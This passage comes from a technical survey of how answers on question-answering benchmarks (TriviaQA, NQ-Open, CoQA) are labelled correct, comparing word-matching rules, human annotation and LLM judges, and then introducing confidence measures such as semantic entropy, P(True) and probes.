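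The fourth rule, ROUGE-L, also takes word order into account. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE scores in 2004 to grade automatic summaries. Let $\ell(a,r)$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that the answer $a$ and the reference $r$ share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is $P=\ell/|a|$, recall is $R=\ell/|r|$, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,r)=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,\ell(a,r)}{|a|+|r|}.$$

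This is the formula for token F1 with $\ell$ in place of the number of shared words. Since $\ell$ cannot exceed that number, ROUGE-L is never higher than token F1 on the same words.

The table applies all four rules after the same clean-up of case, punctuation and articles. (ROUGE software usually keeps articles, so its scores can differ slightly.)

| Model's answer | Right? | Exact match | Substring match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L above 0.3? |
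|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8 September 2010" | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "September 8, 2010" | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on 8 September 2010" | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| "It came out on 8 October 2010" | No | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |

Exact match rejects the wrong date but also two of the three right answers. Substring match rejects one right answer because it is written in the American format, with the month first. The common rule "ROUGE-L above 0.3" accepts all four answers, including the wrong date, which shares two of the reference answer's three words.

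A higher cutoff does not solve the problem. If the full sentence gave the date as "September 8, 2010", it would score 0.33, which is less than the wrong answer's 0.40, so any cutoff that accepts this right answer also accepts the wrong one. All four rules also fail when a right answer shares no words with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a question about what a topographic map shows, where the model answered "elevation" and the reference answer was "relief".

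### The cutoff and the length of the answer

The 0.3 rule comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who also reported accuracy under stricter rules. The model's answers are the same in every row of this table.

| Rule | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 50.6% | 82.4% |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 76.6% |
| Exact match | 39.4% | 64.6% |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by 11 percentage points on TriviaQA and 18 on CoQA. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that several other studies use a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5, while some try the whole range from 0.1 to 1. They list Kuhn and colleagues under 0.5, but the main results in the Kuhn paper use 0.3. Accuracy figures from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same questions.

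A fixed cutoff also penalises long answers. Suppose an answer of $n$ words contains the whole reference answer, which has $m$ words. Then $\ell=m$, and the answer passes only if

$$\frac{2m}{n+m}>0.3,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n<\frac{17}{3}\,m.$$

If the reference answer is one word, a response can have at most 5 words to be marked correct. The limit is 11 words for a two-word reference and 16 for a three-word one. In one failure reported in *The Illusion of Progress*, the 12-word answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores only 0.15 because the reference answer is "1813". The study also found that responses of more than 100 tokens from Mistral 7B, a small open model, consistently scored below 0.3, whether right or wrong.

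One remedy is to use only the recall part of ROUGE-L, $\ell/|r|$, which does not depend on the length of the answer. Santilli and colleagues had four annotators label each of 450 model answers. Recall with a cutoff of 1, which requires the model's answer to contain every word of the reference answer in the right order, agreed with the annotators better than the usual version of ROUGE-L. The best cutoff for the usual version also varied from task to task. In the *Amnesia* example, recall with a cutoff of 1 gives the same labels as substring match. Under either rule, a model can pass by listing several guesses if one of them is right, a weakness that Santilli and colleagues point out for recall.

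### The length of the reference list

Most evaluations compare an answer with every reference answer and keep the best match, so a longer list gives the answer more chances to pass. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, counted an average of 13.7 reference answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in NQ-Open. The same rule is therefore stricter on NQ-Open, where the list is more likely to omit an alternative name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar.

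A long list of accepted answers can also let wrong answers through when the matching rule is loose. For the Ascension Day question, TriviaQA wrongly lists Pentecost and its other name, "The fiftieth day". The correct answer, "Ascension Day", passes only because it shares the word "day" with that entry, which gives it a ROUGE-L score of 0.5. The wrong answer "Christmas Day" would pass for the same reason.

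Part of the difference between a model's scores on TriviaQA and NQ-Open therefore comes from their lists of reference answers. It is hard to tell how much, because the questions differ too.

### Twelve systems on NQ-Open

In 2023, two groups had people label answers from many systems and compared those labels with the results of word matching. Newer systems have long since replaced the ones tested, but the studies directly estimate how many right answers word matching marks wrong.

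In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia for evidence. The other two were InstructGPT tested closed-book, once with 64 example questions and answers in the prompt and once without.

The systems produced 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers judged every pair using a search engine, without knowing which system had given the answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly on questions that were ambiguous, required a list or had changing answers. A third person decided these cases.

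| System | Accuracy by exact match | Accuracy by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT with 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR, which copies its answers from Wikipedia | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR², the best system by exact match | 53.2% | 73.1% |
| Average of all 12 systems | 45.3% | 68.9% |

Exact match missed the most correct answers from InstructGPT without examples, which tended to answer in long statements. With examples, InstructGPT ranked eleventh of 12 systems by exact match and first by human judgement. Its lead over the next systems was only eight questions, so first place is uncertain.

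Kamalloo and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. Most of this disagreement comes from InstructGPT. Without its two entries, the published scores give a τ of about 0.66 for exact match. Exact match was thus a passable way to rank systems that all gave short answers, but a poor one when some systems answered at length.

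Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected.

| Main reasons for the mismatch | Share of the 493 answers | Example of a right answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | "1995" |
| The question has more right answers than the dataset lists | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service", for a government monopoly | Other monopolies |
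| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" | "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference answer | 14% | "Mestizos", for Mexico's largest ethnic group | "K'iche" |

Just over half of the mismatches were therefore differences of wording, which a better rule could in principle fix. The second and fourth groups, about a third of the total, came from faults in the question or the list of answers.

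The researchers tested a better rule, pattern matching, on CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions whose reference answers are written as patterns. A pattern can allow for both "8 September" and "September 8", for example. Pattern matching ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two InstructGPT entries, but it still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. NQ-Open has no such patterns, and someone would have to write them for each question.

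### Five systems on both datasets

Wang and colleagues labelled far more answers, nearly 25,000. They tested three OpenAI models; Microsoft's Bing Chat, which searched the web; and FiD, which generates short answers from 100 Wikipedia passages. They used exact match for FiD and the more lenient substring match for the others, whose answers averaged 31 to 50 tokens while FiD's averaged five.

They began with the 3,610 questions of NQ-Open and 2,000 from TriviaQA, then removed questions whose answers change over time and questions with badly damaged reference answers. For example, the reference answer to a question about the season of *Gossip Girl* in which Bart Bass dies was a single opening bracket. This left 3,020 questions from NQ-Open and 1,938 from TriviaQA, losses of 16% and 3%.

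Wang and colleagues kept questions whose only fault was a false reference answer. One asks whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first, and the reference answer is "film", although the novel came out in 1976, before the film. They labelled the models' answers against these references, so even their human labels contain some of the datasets' mistakes.

| System | Natural Questions: matching | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: matching | TriviaQA: people |
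|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |

People and word matching rank the systems almost identically by these figures. FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 swap places on Natural Questions, and the rankings on TriviaQA are the same. Another table in the same paper gives different human scores, including 80.3% for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, and shows many more changes of rank. The scores above are probably correct, because they agree with the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for word matching.

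Precision, the share of accepted answers that people also judged right, was at least 96% for every system on both datasets. Recall, the share of right answers that the rule accepted, was about 90% on TriviaQA but only 76% to 85% on Natural Questions. This gap fits the different lengths of the reference lists, although people also found the Natural Questions answers harder to judge. A second annotator agreed with the first on about 96% of them, compared with 99% or more for TriviaQA.

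In rare cases, substring match accepts a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question asking who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Substring match would accept a response that mentions F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend of Ernest Hemingway and never says who wrote the book.

For better models, a larger share of the answers the rule rejects are correct. On TriviaQA, the rule rejected 29% of GPT-3.5's answers and 18% of GPT-4's. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the rejected GPT-3.5 answers were correct, compared with nearly half of the rejected GPT-4 answers.

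Both studies tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, called InstructGPT in the first and GPT-3.5 in the second. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 12.6% by exact match in the first study and 50.7% by substring match in the second. People judged 71.4% of its answers correct in the first study and 65.5% in the second. The first study's margin of error is about 5 points, and the two groups used different questions and guidelines. Wang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it gave fewer items than the question asked for, while Kamalloo and colleagues accepted a single item from a list. Human labels are a better standard than word matching, but they also depend on the guidelines the labellers follow.

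### Results for newer models

*The Illusion of Progress* repeated the comparison in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared the 0.3 rule with an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether each answer is right. All the prompts asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", and some also included five examples of short answers.

| Model and dataset | No examples: ROUGE-L | No examples: LLM judge | Five examples: ROUGE-L | Five examples: LLM judge |
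|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2% | 43.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8% | 71.1% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |

These results confirm the main finding of 2023, that word matching underestimates accuracy and does so most when models answer at length. They also confirm that it can distort comparisons between models. Without examples, Llama appears three times as accurate as Mistral on NQ-Open, but the judge puts them only 4 points apart. Examples of short answers narrowed the gap between the two methods in all four cases. (Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open fell according to the judge, at least partly because it declined to answer 692 questions with examples and only 139 without.)

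The results are less clear on whether word matching is stricter on NQ-Open. With examples, the gap for Llama was smaller on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA. But a small gap in accuracy does not mean the labels agree, because right answers the rule rejects can offset wrong answers it accepts.

People also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers for the study, and their labels agreed with the judge much more often than with ROUGE-L. However, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the agreement figures don't show how often either method is wrong in general.

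### When word matching is good enough

Word matching costs almost nothing, even for hundreds of thousands of answers, and the same rule applied to the same answers always gives the same labels. Labels from an online language model can change when its provider updates it. Wang and colleagues say such updates are one reason why others cannot fully reproduce the results in their paper. It is also easy to find out why a matching rule rejected an answer.

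The rules work best when answers are short. Kuhn and colleagues put ten example questions with brief answers in their TriviaQA prompt and cut off any further questions the model generated. They checked 200 answers from each dataset by hand. The 0.3 rule matched their labels for 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. With samples of this size, the true rate of wrong labels could plausibly be 2% to 8% on TriviaQA and 7% to 16% on CoQA.

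Those error rates were tolerable for TriviaQA in 2023, when the model got about half the questions wrong, but they would be too high for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Keeping answers short doesn't always make word matching reliable either. FiD's answers averaged five tokens, but exact match rejected 15% of its correct answers on Natural Questions and 10% on TriviaQA.

The survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists exact match and F1 as the metrics for both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Studies of confidence have since been moving away from word matching on these datasets. *RePPL* (2025) still uses ROUGE-L in a supplementary experiment, but *DRIFT* (2026) calls string matching unreliable and uses GPT-4o to label the answers instead. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) keeps a token F1 cutoff of 50% for SQuAD but uses a language model to label answers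 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Researchers can also combine the methods by using exact or substring match as a first filter, much as Estienne and colleagues did for their TriviaQA subset. In Wang and colleagues' Natural Questions data, matching accepted 59% of answers, and about 2% of those were wrong. People or a language model would then need to check only the other 41%, more than a third of which were right. The 0.3 rule is a less suitable filter because it can accept a wrong date or number that shares enough words with the right one.

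## Labelling answers with a language model

An LLM judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It can recognise that "elevation" and "relief" are the same answer to a question about topographic maps, which no word-matching rule can do. But its labels depend on what researchers instruct it to decide, which varies between studies.

### Three kinds of judge

Some judges only compare the answer with the reference. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave a large model the question, the answer and the reference answer, and asked only whether the two answers matched. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise tells its judge to ignore outside knowledge. The judge receives the whole list of reference answers and returns a score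 from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with a written justification. Answers that score above 0.5 count as correct.

Other judges may use their own knowledge. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, told GPT-4.1 to evaluate each answer by real-world facts, with the reference answers as an aid, because these may not cover every valid response. The judge is given all the reference answers at once and replies only "True" or "False", and a partly correct answer counts as false. They used it on 9,960 TriviaQA questions and 3,610 from Natural Questions.

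A third kind of judge rates how consistent the answer is with the reference, from 0 to 100. Lin and colleagues used this design with a cutoff of 70. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) kept that cutoff for tests on other datasets. Software could not always find the rating in the original judge's reply, so McCabe and colleagues asked the judge to put it between two tags and included a worked example.

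When a question has several reference answers, McCabe and colleagues have the judge rate the answer against each one separately and keep the highest rating. This could let more wrong answers through on TriviaQA, which has about 14 accepted answers per question. If the judge rated a wrong answer above 70 in 1% of comparisons, and these mistakes were independent, the answer would pass at least one of 14 comparisons with probability $1-0.99^{14}$, or 13%. Mistakes about the same answer are probably related, which would make the true figure lower. Showing the judge the whole list at once avoids the problem and takes one call instead of 14.

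Judges that only compare texts differ most from judges that use their own knowledge when the reference answer is wrong. TriviaQA lists Pentecost as the festival 40 days after the resurrection, so a judge that only compares texts should reject the correct answer, "Ascension Day", while one that uses its own knowledge could accept it. But a judge that uses its own knowledge could also accept a wrong answer because it has learned the same error as the model it is marking. Its knowledge is of little use on CoQA, where a question such as who visited Jessica on her 80th birthday can be answered only from the passage.

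Semantic entropy gives one number per question, not per answer, so researchers who test it also have to choose which answer to label. Hoche and colleagues mostly labelled one additional answer, which the model generated by taking the most probable word at each step. They also tried labelling all 20 sampled answers and taking the majority label, which raised the AUROC scores slightly but did not change the conclusions.

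### Supported by the reference or factually correct

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two standards that a judge might apply. They note that researchers use "hallucination", meaning a fluent statement that is made up or false, for answers that fail either standard.

Let $C(a)$ be the set of factual claims in an answer $a$, and let $R$ be the set of reference answers. $R\models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R\models\neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. Let $F$ be the set of false claims about something specific, such as a name, date or number. With 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, the two definitions are

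$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R\not\models c \text{ for at least one } c \text{ in } C(a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\in F \text{ or } R\models\neg c \text{ for at least one } c \text{ in } C(a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An answer fails under the support definition ($y_{\text{faith}}$) if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails under the factual definition ($y_{\text{fact}}$) only if it makes a claim that contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. The table shows both definitions applied to a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, with the reference answer "1813".

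| Answer | Hallucination by the support definition? | Hallucination by the factual definition? |
|---|---|---|
| "1813" | No | No |
| "Jane Austen wrote it, and it came out in 1813" | Yes | No |
| "Charlotte Brontë wrote it, and it came out in 1813" | Yes | Yes |
| "1847" | Yes | Yes |
| "I am not sure" | No | No |

The definitions give different labels only for the answer that names Jane Austen. Everything in that answer is true, but "1813" is not evidence of who wrote the book. A judge that applies the support definition literally will therefore reject a correct answer for including a true detail. Longer answers contain more such details, so the definition penalises models that give them.

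Neither definition is quite the same as correctness. The answer that names Charlotte Brontë gives the right year, and a quiz-setter would probably accept it. "I am not sure" contains no false claim, so it gets the same label as a correct answer, while exact match would mark it wrong. If a researcher used these labels to measure correctness, every low-confidence refusal would count as a low-confidence correct answer and reduce AUROC. Refusals need to be labelled separately or left out.

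### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters. They drew 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 99 from TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered all 300 questions, for 900 answers in total. The models were not told to be brief, and 258 answers broke off at the length limit.

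One person labelled all 900 answers by the factual definition. The annotators compared each answer with the reference first and searched the web if the reference did not settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271 (90.3%). Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

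$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Chance agreement was about 50% here, and kappa was 0.808. On the TriviaQA answers alone it was 0.796.

Seven language models then judged the same 900 answers under two main prompts. Under the support prompt, the judge had to flag any claim that the reference contradicted or did not support, without using outside knowledge. The factual prompt stated that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction, and included a series of yes-or-no questions for the judge to answer. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels, averaged over the three answering models, and its errors on all 900 answers. "Rejected" counts answers that the judge flagged although the annotator had found no hallucination, and "accepted" counts hallucinations that the judge missed.

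| Judge | Kappa, support prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Wrongly rejected / wrongly accepted, support prompt | Wrongly rejected / wrongly accepted, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 / 50 | 65 / 90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 / 61 | 51 / 136 |
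| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 / 48 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

Under the support prompt, every judge erred mostly by rejecting answers that people had accepted. GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 answers without hallucinations, including 144 of Mistral's 147. Its average kappa was 0.19, compared with 0.40 for ROUGE-L with a tuned cutoff, so a strong judge with the wrong instructions did worse than word matching. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected only 84 answers. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the prompt alone which standard a judge will apply.

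With the factual prompt, the two strongest judges and GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotator almost as often as two people agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on 112 of the 900 answers (12.4%), while the two people disagreed on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled. The smaller judges did worse, and Llama 3 8B accepted 260 of the 401 hallucinations. It had passed a check of six simple cases with the same prompt, so a judge that handles easy examples may still fail on real answers.

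The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a structured version of the support prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four prompts.

| GPT-5-mini's kappa on all 900 answers | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support definition | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual definition | 0.71 | 0.74 |

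The definition accounted for most of the difference. Structure helped little with the factual definition and made results worse with the support definition. In another experiment, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from a set of answers before judging them with the support prompt. The share of acceptable answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which confirms that the extra details caused much of the problem.

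Valjakka and colleagues give separate TriviaQA results only for GPT-5-mini. Changing from the support prompt to the factual prompt raised kappa from 0.448 to 0.805 on Llama's answers, from 0.543 to 0.821 on Gemma's and from 0.041 to 0.597 on Mistral's. With the factual prompt, agreement on Llama's and Gemma's answers was about as high as the agreement between the two people, although each result is based on only 100 answers. Mistral's answers tended to be longer, which probably made them harder to judge.

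The comparison favours the factual prompt to some extent, because the human annotators used the same definition. Annotators who applied the support definition would have agreed more with the support prompt. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this and do not argue that factual correctness is always the right standard. When a system has to summarise a document, for example, support from the document may be what matters.

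The support prompt is also stricter than many prompts in use. Hoche and colleagues asked only whether an answer matched the reference, and intended their judge to tolerate some extra wording. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar prompt to have GPT-4 check whether two answers meant the same. Valjakka and colleagues classify that prompt as a test of support, but they did not run one like it, and it would probably reject fewer correct answers than their own support prompt did.

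An entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another, provides a stricter test of support. Valjakka and colleagues tried one, and it rejected 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. The form of the reference may be part of the reason. Hoche and colleagues gave another entailment model 1,000 correct NQ-Open answers in full sentences, each paired with its reference, as in "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris". The average score was only 0.27 out of 1, although the two texts in each pair gave the same answer.

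### Wrong references, related models and repeated runs

Even the factual definition depends on the reference answer being right. "Ascension Day" counts as a hallucination under both definitions because it contradicts the incorrect reference answer, "Pentecost". A judge that follows its instructions perfectly will reproduce such mistakes, and two judges can agree because both used the same wrong reference.

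When judges disagree about an answer, the reference answer may be faulty. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examined TriviaQA questions on which judges gave different labels. One had "(Wild) at" as its accepted answer, perhaps a garbled form of "Wild Cat". Another accepted Justin Trudeau, although the right answer depended on the date. The paper gives selected examples and no count of faults, so it does not show how common the problem is. Reading the answers on which two judges disagree may still be an efficient way to find faulty references.

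A judge might also be biased towards answers from its own model family, either because of their style or because it makes the same factual errors. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade answers from GPT-3.5 itself and from other models. Hoche and colleagues avoided this overlap on their text questions by using a Qwen model to judge the Llama answers they used for training, and a Llama model to judge the test answers, which came from Qwen, Phi and Mistral models.

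There is little evidence on how large this effect is for short factual answers. In the experiment with 900 answers, two judges, Gemma and Llama, marked their own output as well as that of other models. Under the factual prompt, Gemma accepted 33% of its own hallucinations, 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Llama accepted 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Both judges were therefore more lenient towards Mistral than towards themselves. But both are small models, and the answers may have differed in how easy the errors were to spot. Valjakka and colleagues do not treat these results as evidence that self-marking is unbiased.

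Labels can also change when the same judge marks the same answers again. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the factual prompt. On Llama's 300 answers, the judge's errors fell from 36 to 28 and kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811. On the other two sets, kappa changed by less than 0.01. The change in kappa on Llama's answers is twice as large as the improvement from adding structure to the factual prompt (0.025 on all 900 answers), so a single run cannot reliably show which of two similar prompts is better.

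Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Addressing Pitfalls* found that temperature had a relatively minor effect on judges, but that the same judge could give different labels under different prompts. Setting the temperature to zero is sensible, but it does not make a badly chosen prompt reliable.

### When a judge makes few errors

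Judges do much better on short answers. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the annotator on only 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. Their disagreement rose to 18–19% when an answer ran to at least 96 tokens and was complete, and to 20–23% when it broke off. People also agreed less on the answers that broke off, but the decline was smaller.

Ren and colleagues designed their evaluation to reduce errors by the judge. The answering model had to put a single final answer in a box, and a program extracted it. If the model had declined to answer, the program recorded that without using the judge. Otherwise the judge, run at temperature zero, followed strict instructions to compare the boxed answer with the reference and reply "Yes" or "No".

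Ren and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and found one answer, a longer paraphrase, that the judge had labelled differently from a person. The judge's true error rate could plausibly be somewhat higher than 5%. The upper limit would be 5% if the judge had marked all 100 outputs, but it marked fewer because some were refusals. The questions also came from other datasets, including competition mathematics, where a final answer is often a number.

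*Complementing Self-Consistency* provides evidence more directly relevant to TriviaQA. Its researchers checked 100 of Mistral's answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions and disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. They also compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 100 answers. The judges gave identical scores to 93, different scores but the same label to five, and opposite labels to two. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o on both of the answers labelled differently.

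These checks suggest that a good judge mislabels roughly 1% to 6% of short answers. Like faulty reference answers, these errors matter most for models that are rarely wrong, but such models also leave few rejected answers to check. If a model got 4% of TriviaQA's 9,960 questions wrong, and the judge mislabelled 4% of both its right and its wrong answers, the judge would reject about 8% of all the answers, or roughly 800. People could read that many and restore the correct ones, but they would not find the wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

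## Confidence measures tested on the three datasets

Once every answer is labeled correct or incorrect, researchers can test how well a confidence measure separates the two groups. Most of the measures tested on these datasets use one of five signals: the probabilities of the answer's words, the variation among several sampled answers, the model's judgment of whether its own answer is correct, a confidence score that the model writes out, or the model's internal activations.

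### Five kinds of measure applied to one question

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example question "Of which European country is 'fado' the national music?" Llama 2 70B named Portugal in every answer they show. A less certain model could also give Portugal as its main answer.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability. The probability of an answer $s$ with $n$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product

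$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid x,s_{<i}),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long answers tend to have low probabilities. Length correction replaces the product with the geometric mean, $p(s\mid x)^{1/n}$. Perplexity, a common uncertainty measure, is 1 divided by this mean.

If each word is one token and the model answers "Portugal" with a probability of 0.9, its confidence is 0.9. If it instead answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal" and gives each of the seven words a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.48, even though the probability of "Portugal" is the same. Length correction brings the confidence back to 0.9.

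Length correction can also hide real doubt. If "Portugal" has a probability of 0.5 and the other six words have 0.99 each, the product is 0.47 and the corrected value is 0.90. Both values are almost the same as before, so neither version distinguishes doubt about the country from doubt about the wording.

Semantic entropy is meant to solve this problem. Suppose the model answers the question ten times.

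| Sampled answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Portugal" | 4 | Portugal |
| "It's Portugal" | 2 | Portugal |
| "Fado is the national music of Portugal" | 1 | Portugal |
| "Spain" | 2 | Spain |
| "Italy" | 1 | Italy |

The shares of the three meanings are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.80.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30. Counting each of the five wordings as a separate answer would give 1.47, much of it from the three ways of naming Portugal.

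This version uses only the text of the answers, while the original adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

A third approach, usually called P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The prompt lists the sampled answers as brainstormed ideas, then gives one of them, such as "Portugal", as a proposed answer to be marked true or false. The measure is the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next token. The prompt includes worked examples because the method does poorly without them.

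Other methods, such as that of Tian and colleagues (2023), prompt the model to give its confidence as a number like 0.8 or a phrase like "almost certain", either with the answer or after it. These methods need only the model's text, so they also work for models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the correctness labels from the model's activations, which are the numbers computed inside the model. Researchers train it on activations recorded as the model processes thousands of questions and answers. For the fado question, the probe takes the activations at the end of the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1.

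| Measure | Extra answers to sample | Access to the model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | None | Token probabilities | None |
| Semantic entropy | Usually 5 to 20 | Text, sometimes also token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Usually about 10 | Token probabilities | 10 to 20 in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | None |
| Probe | None once trained | Internal activations | Often thousands |

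### The study that paired TriviaQA with CoQA

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in a paper that also made TriviaQA and CoQA a standard pair. They used TriviaQA as a closed-book test and CoQA as an open-book test, with about 8,000 questions from each. They tested four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, without further training. For each question, they labelled one main answer as correct or incorrect with their 0.3 ROUGE-L rule and sampled ten more answers to measure uncertainty.

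The answers were grouped using DeBERTa, a much smaller entailment model. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other when read with the question. The question is included because "Portugal" alone makes no claim that could imply a full sentence. In a check of 300 cases from each dataset, DeBERTa's judgments matched human labels about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA.

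The table gives results for the largest model, which got about half of the TriviaQA questions and 82% of the CoQA questions right.

| OPT with 30 billion parameters | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings among ten answers, when the main answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings among ten answers, when the main answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.767 |
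| AUROC of length-corrected entropy without grouping | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but it beat length-corrected entropy by only 0.026 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings worked almost as well on TriviaQA but did much worse on CoQA, where the model rarely gave more than two different answers even when it was wrong.

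P(True) performed far worse. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Kadavath and colleagues used a larger model, with 52 billion parameters, and 20 worked examples instead of ten. The result therefore showed that OPT was poor at judging its own answers, but did not rule out the method.

The results also depended on the temperature at which Kuhn and colleagues sampled answers. A low temperature makes the ten answers too similar to show the model's uncertainty, while a high temperature produces more mistakes. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on both datasets. At 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy at grouping them fell to 61%. Kadavath and colleagues had used a temperature of 1.0, so some of the older entropy results probably understate how well those measures can work.

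### When length correction helps

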